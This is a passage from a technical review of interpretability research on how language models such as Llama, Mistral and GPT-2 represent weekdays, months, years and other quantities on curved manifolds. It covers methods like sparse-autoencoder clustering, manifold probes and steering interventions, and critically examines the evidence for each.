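| Seven tight clusters around a circle | high | 0.29 |
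| Two equally common directions, never active together | above 0 | at least 0.5 |

The normal distribution has the lowest mixture index but is fully separable, so a search needs both indices.

### Clustering dictionary directions

To find candidate multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues clustered the dictionary directions by cosine similarity. For the language model Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 directions to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. A whole circle can end up in one cluster because neighbours link up in a chain, even though opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle would form one cluster, because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, but five would not, because their neighbours have a cosine of only 0.31.

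For each cluster, the procedure rebuilds the activations from the cluster's directions alone, leaving out inputs on which none of those directions is active. It then computes the two indices on pairs of successive principal components. On synthetic data, it recovered two circles almost exactly. But each synthetic activation contained only one of the circles, so the SAE never had to separate concepts that occur together.

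In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half. They found weekdays, months and years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively by the separability index times one minus the mixture index. Another way of combining the indices put the months 105th. The indices therefore narrow the search, but a person still has to recognise the features. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found weekdays and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They don't know whether such features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or are missed by this kind of clustering.

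The plots of the circles leave out the first principal component, which measures the overall strength of the representation. When this component is included, the shape is closer to a cone.

### Changing the weekday

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing, so having a circle is not enough for a model to calculate with it.

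To change the starting day, they fitted a linear probe from the top five principal components of the activations to a point on a circle. They replaced this point with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It also usually had a larger effect than replacing all five components, but that comparison isn't fair because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, which could still contain information about the original day.

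The plane from the SAE cluster gives a better test of unsupervised discovery because finding it required no labels, although labels were still needed to place the days on a circle within it. The researchers took both circles from layer 8 of Mistral and used them there and at neighbouring layers. For two of these layers, the table shows the average logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so negative values mean the change worked.

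| Source of the plane | Layer 8 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to labelled prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| SAE cluster | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.01 makes the new answer about 7.5 times as probable as the original. The probe's plane worked somewhat better than the SAE's at layer 8, but only the SAE's plane worked at layer 6, possibly because the SAE learned from over a billion tokens of varied text, whereas the probe could adapt to peculiarities of the weekday prompts. The comparison covers only one task in one model. When the researchers moved the point to other positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on its angle, although it is disputed whether angles between two days mean anything.

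### One compact group, many pieces or a mix

Clustering by cosine similarity works if an SAE covers a manifold with a chain of similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues asked when SAEs do this. They assume superposition and distinguish three possible outcomes for each manifold.

| Outcome | Directions for the manifold | Active at one point | Joint activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | as few as its subspace has dimensions | all of them | active together |
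| Shattering | many | one or a few, different in each region | exclude each other |
| Dilution | many | a subset that overlaps with its neighbours' | mixed |

Their main theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k dictionary directions, and every pair of directions in the whole dictionary has an absolute cosine of at most μ, where μ < 1/(2k − 1). Then an ideal sparse decomposition that reconstructs the manifold accurately uses almost only those k directions.

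Real SAEs are unlikely to meet these conditions. For a circle, k is 2 and every cosine would have to be below 1/3, but the clusters in Mistral's dictionary contain thousands of pairs with cosines of at least 0.5. The ideal decomposition also allows negative coefficients. Without them, two directions can reproduce a whole circle only if the offset b moves the wedge between them to contain the circle. Engels and colleagues found this in an SAE with only two directions. Since b is the same for every input, both directions would then have to be active to cancel b even on inputs without the concept. The theorem also assumes that the right directions are in the dictionary, so it can't be used to predict what training produces.

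Bhalla and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic 128-dimensional activations built from 48 known manifolds, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with four present in each activation. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they selected as many of the SAE's directions as the manifold's subspace has dimensions and computed the R² of a reconstruction from those alone. This R² was highest when the SAE could use about four active directions per activation. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more they became diluted.

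However, four active directions can't completely capture four of these manifolds. Their subspaces have 2.6 dimensions on average, so an activation needs ten or eleven directions. The benchmark is also easier than a real network in one respect. The 48 subspaces together have only 126 dimensions, so a linear map could separate them almost perfectly.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They found dilution, in which reconstructing a manifold takes far more directions than its subspace has dimensions, and each direction covers a limited region that overlaps with others. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one direction is active for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other end.

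When the concept was the year, some directions were active once every ten years and others indicated the decade. The ten-year pattern probably arises because Llama 3.1 splits a year such as 1975 into "197" and "5", and the activations came from the last token.

Individual directions also differed between SAEs, but the SAEs assigned similar positions to points on a known manifold. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated training with different random seeds and similarly found that directions that didn't reappear individually still lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did. Most of these unstable directions responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect on the model's predictions, so a reproducible subspace isn't necessarily important.

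### Grouping directions by joint activity

Cosine similarity can fail to group the directions of one manifold. Under capture, for example, the two directions for a circle may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues propose to group directions by when they are active instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if direction i is active and to −1 otherwise, and fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

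p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The terms hᵢ account for how often each direction is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two directions tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given all the others. A direction that is active on 90% of inputs is also active on 90% of the inputs where an unrelated direction is active, but their coupling is still zero.

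A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups directions that are strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively. For each group, the researchers check whether a few principal components account for most of the variation. They then project the activations onto the span of the group's dictionary directions. These projections showed the shapes of known manifolds more faithfully than the coefficients did.

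In Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise the measurements in scientific text are. No test on labelled data has yet confirmed that interpretation.

The evidence that couplings work better than cosine similarity is weak. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings and the conditional probability of joint activity separated the three concepts best, and cosine similarity failed. But the researchers had used labels to select the nine directions. If they used the same greedy search as for R², the search would favour directions that each explain something new. Such directions tend to be nearly perpendicular, which puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage.

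Estimating the couplings also takes a lot of data, especially when a manifold has shattered. If two unrelated directions are each active on one token in 1,000, they are active together about once in a million tokens, so never seeing them together in a million tokens doesn't show that they exclude each other. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after about five million tokens in which they are never active together.

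Dilution, which is what real SAEs show, is even harder because positive and negative couplings mix and the groups become less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues therefore call the procedure a workaround and recommend new methods for finding manifolds directly.

One unsupervised method learns blocks of several directions and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. Within an active block, coefficients can take any value, including negative ones. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on synthetic sums of manifolds. A single block explained 93–97% of the variance of its manifold, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. These conditions were favourable because the data matched the method's assumptions. In the image models they studied, the concepts the method found typically had two to four dimensions. It is not yet known whether the method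 works as well in language models.

### Bracket depth and the size of numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) checked how well SAE directions in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B cover quantities with known values. The character-count manifold in Claude 3.5 Haiku inspired their study. For each quantity, they counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the centroids.

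In each Gemma model, they also examined the 20 SAE directions whose average activity varied most with the quantity. They call a direction selective if its highest average is more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its average only rises or only falls as the quantity increases. The last three columns are for Gemma-2-2B.

| Quantity | Components | Selective | Monotonic | Best probe score |
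|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.54 |
| Row of a table | 1–4 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.75 |
| Indentation of code | 2–3 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.94 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.54 |

The score is R² for the order of magnitude and accuracy for the rest. Bassi and Tomar conclude that SAE directions divide up the range of bracket depths cleanly, with some active outside all brackets and others at particular depths, but don't form an orderly family for the size of numbers.

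The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. The centroids for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so the single component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. Suppose the centroid for depth 0 lies 10 units from the mean of the other ten, and those ten each lie 1 unit from their mean in unrelated directions. One component would still explain 90% of the variance, even though the other depths would have no order. The probe was also only 54% accurate on new data, compared with at least 99% in training.

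Activity along a direction that covers the middle of a range has to rise and then fall, so the lack of monotonic directions for numbers isn't evidence against tiling. The erratic activity that Bassi and Tomar report is better evidence against it. Even so, the numbers may lie on a manifold that this analysis can't detect. If they lie on a helix with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, averaging over all numbers from 10 to 99 removes the circles.

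Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity has a simple one-dimensional manifold if a model can compute it from the current token alone. This explanation is doubtful for bracket depth, since the same bracket can occur at any depth. They call the explanation tentative because it is based on only four tasks.

### Using both kinds of method

A search without labels can find concepts that nobody thought to label, such as uncertainty about measurements. It can also find unexpected values of a known concept. In Mistral's clusters, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. A probe fitted to the seven days of the week or the twelve months would have had no label for either.

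The main weakness of such a search is that it misses many features. Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,500 clusters in two models and recognised five manifolds. Failing to find a concept this way is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. The concept may be spread over several clusters, or belong to the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, which was up to 15% of the variance in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments.

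With labels, researchers can look for a weak signal in the full activation and measure it on held-out data. For example, Engels and colleagues could not see the answers to the weekday questions in the top principal components at layer 25 of Mistral. A clear circle of answers appeared after they used a regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the number of days alone.

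It therefore makes sense to search first and then probe. For the measurement manifold, a researcher could read the inputs along the curve and guess that they vary in the size of the error. The researcher could then write new prompts with stated errors from 0.1% to 50%, balanced by topic and wording, and fit the Manifold Probe to them. The probe should use the full activations, since the SAE cluster may lack some of the manifold's dimensions.

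To check that both methods found the same feature, the researcher can compute what fraction of each encoding vector's squared length lies in the span of the cluster's directions. For ten directions and activations with 4,096 entries, the fraction expected by chance is about 0.24%. Other clusters of the same size provide a more realistic baseline.

An SAE can also reveal confounders after a researcher has fitted a curve. For release dates, the researcher can list the SAE directions whose activity changes most with the year. If one of them responds to hip-hop, genre belongs among the properties to balance.

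## Testing whether the model uses the manifold

In Llama 2-7b, a probe can read a work's release year from the last token of its title up to the final layers. But when Modell altered the year represented at that token, the model's answers changed only if the alteration was made before about layer 20.

Researchers can change activations in several ways, and some changes test more than others. Adding noise to a subspace can show that the model depends on it. Adding a point on the manifold to an activation can show that particular directions lead to particular answers. Moving an activation along the manifold tests whether the model uses the manifold's shape, and swapping parts of activations between two inputs can test what the model computes from the manifold.

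### Noise in the fitted subspace

Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the activation of a date's or time's last token at the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. If W is the projection that SMDS fitted, the changed activation is

x′ = x + W⁺ε,

where ε is a list of m independent normal numbers with variance σ², and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, so that WW⁺ is the identity. (They write W⁻¹, but W isn't square.) The projected point therefore moves by exactly ε. On a circle of radius 1 that represents the year, noise with σ = 0.1 blurs a date by about six days, and noise with σ = 1 is as large as the circle's radius.

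Tiblias and colleagues chose the three tasks on which their models were most accurate: finding the earliest date, the date in a given season and the time in a given part of the day. Accuracy fell gradually as they added more noise to the fitted subspace, even when it had only two dimensions. Noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect if the subspace had fewer than 100 dimensions. At low values of σ², noise in all dimensions reduced accuracy more than noise in the fitted subspace. Noise had weaker effects at later layers. They suggest that by then the information has spread to other tokens, from which the model can reconstruct the manifold.

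The comparison with random subspaces shows that not every small disturbance makes the model fail, but it is a lenient test. Activations in this model have 3,072 entries, so noise with variance σ² in each of 100 random directions has a variance of only about 0.03σ² along any particular direction. Most random directions also contain little that the model could use. A better comparison would be a subspace in which activations naturally vary as much as they do in the fitted one.

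The length of the noise also matters. In the earlier ellipse example, the readout vectors had lengths of 0.25 and 0.8, so moving each coordinate by 1 takes changes of length 4 and 1.25, respectively. Noise with the same σ² in a random subspace with perpendicular unit vectors would be shorter, and it might have a weaker effect for that reason alone.

Adding noise can't test the manifold's shape. In the prompts about dates, the last token of the date is the name of the month, and at the first layer its activation is still close to the vector for the word itself. The noise may just make month names hard to tell apart, which would lower accuracy whether the model represents months on a circle, on a line or in twelve unrelated directions.

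Tiblias and colleagues also found that the score for the best shape was correlated with accuracy (r = 0.56, p = 0.008), though only in the three Llama models, which performed above chance. This is weaker evidence than the noise experiment. The p-value corresponds to 21 data points, presumably combinations of a model and a task. Scores differ greatly between tasks. Clusters for seasons score above 6 in every model, while lines for durations score around 3. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the scores could correlate with accuracy even if the quality of the manifold had no effect on it.

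### Adding a point of the manifold

Steering with the Manifold Probe tests whether a chosen year leads to that year in the answer. Modell fitted a three-dimensional manifold at each of the 32 layers of Llama 2-7b, and changed the activation at the last token of a title to

x + αφ(z),

where z is the target year and α = 100. The test used 1,400 works that the probe had not seen in training, 200 from each decade. With 70 target years and 32 layers, this gave 2,240 interventions per work. For each one, Modell recorded the probability that the model would complete a sentence about the release date with each year from 1945 to 2025. The measure of success was the total probability of years within two years of the target. A model that spread its answers evenly over 1950 to 2020 would already score about 7%, so Modell compares the results with the model's unsteered answers.

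Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. Its effect fell sharply after layer 15, and it had none from layer 20 on. The success rate and the best layer also depended considerably on the target year. The model's completions formed diagonal streaks when plotted against the target year, which Modell interprets as "some success" at making the model name the chosen year.

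The drop after layer 15 occurs because the model produces the year at a later token, which has to get it from the title through attention. Once the later layers have stopped reading the year from the title's last token, changing it there no longer affects the output. The year can still be decoded from that token because nothing removes it.

The diagonal streaks are a good control. Vectors for different years come from the same subspace, so general damage from a large change can't explain why each vector tends to produce its own year. The streaks are also evidence that the representation has more than one dimension. If the manifold were a straight line through its mean at 1985, the vectors for 1990 and 2010 would point in the same direction. Multiplied by 100, both would push the activation far beyond 2020, and the model could not sensibly distinguish the two targets. A bent curve can give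 each year its own direction from the mean. If the curve consists of the first two half-waves from the earlier account of gradual change, with the second at half the amplitude of the first, this direction turns steadily through 233° between 1950 and 2020, so no two years share a direction.

But the experiment provides little evidence about the curve at its natural size. The natural way to turn a work from 1975 into one from 2005 would be to add φ(2005) − φ(1975), which moves the activation from one point on the curve to another. With α = 100, the part that represents the year instead becomes φ(1975) + 100φ(2005), which is roughly a hundred times as far from the mean as the curve is. Only the direction of φ(2005) matters at that distance, so a curve with the same directions but quite different distances from the mean would give much the same result.

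The change is probably also large compared with the rest of the activation. If the curve has a variance of 1 and everything else has a variance of 100, as in the earlier example, a typical activation lies about 10 units from the mean, while the added vector is about 100 units long. Llama 2 rescales activations to a standard length before passing them to its attention heads and other components, so the original content would reach those components at about a tenth of its usual strength.

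A weak effect at α = 1 wouldn't prove that the model ignores the manifold, because the artist's name and the other tokens of the title also contain evidence about the date, and a three-dimensional manifold leaves out part of what the model represents. A curve showing the success rate for α between 1 and 100 would be much more informative than a single value.

To check for side effects, Modell measured how often the model still completed the sentence with a valid year. Steering made very little difference, except for targets in the 1950s. The 1950s may be an exception because they are far from the mean date in the data, which would make φ(z), and hence the added vector, unusually long. The check is easy to pass because the rest of the sentence still prompts the model for a year, so the model could give one even if steering had erased everything else about the work. Asking for the artist, or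 whether the work is a song or a film, would reveal such damage.

### Moving along the curve

If the shape of the curve matters, following it should produce different answers from cutting straight across. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths between centroids h₀ and h₁ in Llama 3.1 8B:

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two centroids on the curve, and s is the fitted spline, which turns a position on the curve into an activation. For each pair of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, they placed 50 points along each path. They inserted each point at layer 28, at the last token of each of 16 prompts, and averaged the model's output probabilities over the prompts.

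Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the values in order, for example Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. Along the straight line, probability tended to jump between values that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, the total probability of all unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single value.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers used the curve that they had fitted to the model's output probabilities without any intervention, which they call the behaviour manifold. The distance between an output p and a point q on this curve is

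−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. They took the distance to the nearest point of the behaviour manifold and added it up over the 50 points of a path. They call the total energy, and lower values mean more natural outputs. Dividing the energy by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Concept | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | Overlap, curved | Overlap, straight |
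|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On average, the straight path has about 2.8 times the energy of the curve. But for weekdays and months, the straight path also gives outputs close to natural ones at most points, so the difference must be concentrated in part of the path. The curve's advantage is easier to see for letters and ages.

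Another difference between the paths is that the curved one changes only the top 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, while the straight one replaces the whole activation. This could explain some of the difference in energy for months, with 84 prompts, and ages, with 909. It can't explain the results for weekdays and letters if the components were computed from the same prompts, because those tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts. At most 48 components then contain all the differences between their activations, so the rest of the activation is the same for every prompt and replacing it has no effect. Comparing the energies at the ends of the paths, where both methods insert the same concept value, would show how large the problem is.

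These results fit the earlier finding that distances along the activation curve match distances along the behaviour manifold better than straight-line distances do. The steering experiment adds evidence that activations between the centroids produce the outputs expected from their position on the curve.

The researchers also tested the reverse direction by choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line between the centroids. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve. The R² was 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for a straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

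A perfect match would be surprising for weekdays, because many different activations produce the same output. The search could adjust 32 coordinates, while the probabilities of the seven days and of all other tokens combined include only seven independent numbers. For ages, there are more probabilities than coordinates, yet the match was the poorest. The outputs for ages therefore seem less closely tied to the fitted curve than those for the other concepts.

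In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B read a random walk through 25 arbitrary words that the researchers had arranged in a five-by-five grid. The model's activations reflected the grid, which allowed a useful test of whether the intervention could change one coordinate of a concept separately. Moving along one dimension of the grid on the fitted surface had little effect on the position in the other.

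Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Frames decoded along the curve of car positions showed the car driving smoothly uphill, while those decoded along the straight line showed it blurring and then jumping to its destination. They also report a correlation above 0.99 between distances on this network's activation and behaviour manifolds. This correlation is weaker evidence than the one for the language model, and weaker than the decoded frames, because they calculated the behaviour from the distances between activations and centroids, which makes the two manifolds match partly by construction.

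### Why a straight line can jump

A circle alone doesn't explain the jumps between weekdays. At layer 28 of 32, we can roughly treat the rest of the model as a linear map from activations to logits, so halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, each day's logit is the average of its values at the two ends. Let g(k) be the logit of a day k days away from the one the activation represents. At the halfway point, Monday and Thursday each have a logit of (g(0) + g(3))/2, while Tuesday and Wednesday each have (g(1) + g(2))/2.

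| Logit for days at distance 0, 1, 2, 3 | Monday and Thursday | Tuesday and Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circle: 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Steep fall: 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the days lay on a perfect circle, the days in between would still be the most probable halfway along the line, although the model would be less certain. The probability jumps only if the logits fall steeply at first and then level off, which requires more than two dimensions. The jumps are therefore evidence that the model's output depends on additional bends in the curve.

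The same reasoning helps to interpret an experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, who steered the mean of a distribution in Llama-3.2-1B. For number sequences with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, they wanted the model to predict a mean of 500 instead. They tried adding part of the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 to the activations at the last layer:

x + α(x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀).

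This raised the mean, but the predicted distribution was much wider by the time the mean reached 500. Following a spline through the centroids for the means in between kept the standard deviation close to 100.

If the model's predictions were exactly normal, the straight line should have worked as well. The logit of a number v would be −(v − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives the logits for a mean of 500, with the same standard deviation. The distribution can widen if the logits level off in the tails. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 and the logits peak at 0 but never fall below −4. At 500, both distributions have a logit of −2, so the average is −2. At 300, one has a logit of 0 and the other −4, which also average to −2, and the same is true at 700. The numbers 300, 500 and 700 would then be equally probable. This is a guess about Llama,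 but one could check it by plotting the logits far from the mean.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with probe vectors, which are readout directions. Adding the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 again widened the distribution. Following a smooth curve based on all nine probe vectors kept the standard deviation roughly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500. They note that it's unclear which values of α are meaningful for these vectors, since small changes may do nothing while large ones can make the output degenerate. Steering with encoding directions avoids part of this problem because the fitted manifold provides a natural scale.

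### A circle that the model doesn't calculate with

Even successful steering along a curve doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept. Their results show that the position on the weekday circle at layer 28 affects which day the model names, but not that the model counted forward by moving around this circle.

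Feucht and colleagues found strong evidence that it doesn't, using the same model and similar questions. As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. They located this step by exchanging parts of activations between prompts. If h₁ is the activation from the original prompt and h₂ the one from another prompt, the changed activation is

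h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where R has up to 16 perpendicular columns of length 1. This replaces the part of h₁ that lies in the subspace spanned by R and keeps everything else.

They trained R so that the exchange would transfer one chosen quantity. For example, transferring the starting month from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token, exchanging the starting month worked in more than 95% of cases just before the layer 18 neurons. Just after them, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while exchanging the answer worked nearly every time. So the model combines the starting month and the number of months at this point, several layers before probes can reliably find a circle for the answer.

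The most decisive test uses sums that lead to the same month. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 are the same point because both lead to September. If the model used such a circle to add, the activations for the two sums should be interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant part of these activations into ordinary addition prompts, and the model produced different numbers for the two sums. The activations therefore encoded the full sum, which can't be recovered from a position on a twelve-month circle.

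The same method explained some of the model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the number of months was at most twelve, but often failed with larger numbers. For questions such as "twenty months after October", the transfer into an addition prompt gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions, even though the model had named the wrong month. So the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

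A search that trains R to change the output could find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use, but other evidence makes this unlikely here. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, whose outputs lie largely in the subspace for sums. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition problems from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, accuracy was 86%. The neurons they identified for months, weekdays and hours came from nearly the same set.

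The researchers also trained probes on addition prompts for circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to multiply the target coordinates by 10, and suggest that changing these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. The way they applied the change may also partly explain the need for this scaling. They added the intended change along a readout direction scaled to length 1, so the probe's prediction moves by the intended change times the length of the original weight vector w. If that length is 0.1, for example, multiplying the target by 10 only restores its contribution to the intended size, and nine tenths of the original value remains.

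These findings are consistent with the successful interventions on circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* changed the starting day before the model did the calculation. A model that converts August to 8 and then adds would respond to such a change just as well as one that rotates a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model after the calculation, when it had already represented the answer as a day or month. Both experiments show that the model uses positions on a circle as inputs or outputs of the calculation, but they don't test the calculation itself. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also failed at modular addition when the prompts used plain numbers, as one would expect if models had no general mechanism for calculating on circles.

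The conclusion applies only to one model and to questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues didn't study questions about earlier months or the time between two months. They also didn't study how the model converts 14 into February, and the circle that appears after layer 22 could contribute to that conversion. In other tasks, a model may well use the shape directly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when its attention heads rotate the character-count curve relative to the line-width curve.

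### A checklist of controls

Each of these experiments leaves at least one alternative explanation open, but a few more runs can usually rule it out. Random directions need the most care to choose. A vector with random entries is almost perpendicular to everything the model represents, so it tends to have no effect unless it is very long. The difference between two real activations from unrelated inputs is a more demanding comparison. So is a vector from a probe fitted to shuffled labels, because it comes from the same fitting procedure.

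Two changes of equal length may move the model's output by very different amounts for reasons unrelated to the concept, so it is best to test several lengths for every direction and compare the full curves of output change against length. The range of lengths should include the distance between real points on the manifold.

| Control | What to do | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Matched lengths | Test the manifold and the comparison vectors at the same lengths, including the manifold's natural scale | The effect comes from the size of the change |
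| Random directions | Use random vectors, differences between real activations and probes fitted to shuffled labels | Almost any change would have the same effect |
| Early and late layers | Repeat the intervention at every layer and compare its effect with the probe's R² | The information is left over from an earlier step, or the model has already computed the answer |
| Side effects | Ask unrelated questions about the same input and record the probability of answers outside the concept | The change damages other information |
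| Same part of the activation | Change the same subspace on straight and curved paths | The paths differ in what they replace, not only in shape |
| Floor and ceiling | Include a run without changes and one that replaces the whole activation | The effect is small compared with what is possible at that layer |
| Competing computations | Choose inputs for which two explanations predict different answers | The model uses the same information in another way |

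## Testing whether points between the known values mean anything

When a curve is fitted through the average activations for the seven weekdays, only seven of its points come from data, and a spline interpolates the rest. Most of the activations along a steering path therefore don't correspond to a known value of the concept. It is unclear whether they represent anything, such as Monday night or uncertainty about whether the day is Monday or Tuesday.

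### What a spline takes for granted

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) defines the continuous manifold assumption as the belief that points throughout a manifold correspond to meaningful values of the concept. To support this assumption, researchers would have to show that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect the rest of the computation as intermediate values should.

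A good fit to the known values doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. A periodic cubic spline passes exactly through any seven points. If the seven days had perpendicular vectors of equal length, so that every day was equally far from every other, the spline would still form a smooth loop through them. A roughness penalty has the same weakness. In the Manifold Probe, prediction error depends only on a feature's values at the concept values in the dataset. Two features that agree on all seven days therefore have the same error, and the penalty selects the smoother one. More sentences about the same seven days would improve the averages but provide no evidence about the points between days.

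The seven averages can also hide a continuous quantity. Anything that repeats every day, as clock time does, has the same value at seven points spaced exactly one day apart, so it doesn't show up in the differences between them.

A sensible response to an intermediate activation also doesn't show that the activation represents a real intermediate value. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports an experiment that mixed the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions. The language model treated every mixture as a fruit, although no such fruit exists.

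### Seven sensitivity minima

Gupta and colleagues tested the assumption on weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, with some checks in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted the same kind of periodic spline as Wurgaft and colleagues. For each day, they used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At layer 2, they changed the activation at the weekday token to

x + s(u) − c,

where s(u) is the point at position u on the spline and c is the average for the day in the sentence. They moved u around the ring in equal steps and recorded the response at the full stop, both in the layer 28 residual stream and in the output probabilities.

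The response changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, and this contrast became stronger from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

The researchers also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change at layer 28 for any small change at layer 2. Earlier studies had found that activations from real inputs can lie in regions where small changes have little effect, separated by more sensitive regions. The norm of the Jacobian, which measures sensitivity across all directions combined, had seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday. The minima extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

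The next table shows how many times more sensitive layer 28 (layer 42 in GPT-2 XL) was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

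A continuous representation could also produce the large ratios along the ring. If a model represented the exact time but its later layers used only the day, its response would stay much the same from Monday morning to Monday night, then jump at midnight. Higher sensitivity in every direction is better evidence that activations between the days are unnatural, but the increase is only 12% in Llama and close to zero in GPT-2 XL.

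Weekday names could also cause a sevenfold pattern, because each name is a separate token. Gupta and colleagues therefore chose sentences after which a weekday is an unlikely next word. The weekday names had a total probability of 0.021, compared with 0.739 in the questions about weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Removing the weekday tokens from the output distribution weakened the pattern but didn't eliminate it, and the tokens that tracked the pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

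### Clock time and the weekday angle

If points between two weekdays represent times, sentences that mention a time should produce activations at those points. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's layer 30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in the plane of the weekday circle. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next. They didn't measure the size of these shifts or test whether the model used them.

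Gupta and colleagues did both in Llama, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock hours. The angle shifted in the expected direction but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle encoded the time and noon lay at the weekday's average, the hours would spread about 26° to either side of that average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

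The model did represent clock time, but 99.8% of the variation among the averages for the hours lay outside the plane of the days. The first principal component separated the hours, and the next two separated the days. Llama thus seems to represent a time as a day plus an hour, much as people write it. This is a reasonable way to represent continuous time, but it doesn't use the arcs between days on the ring.

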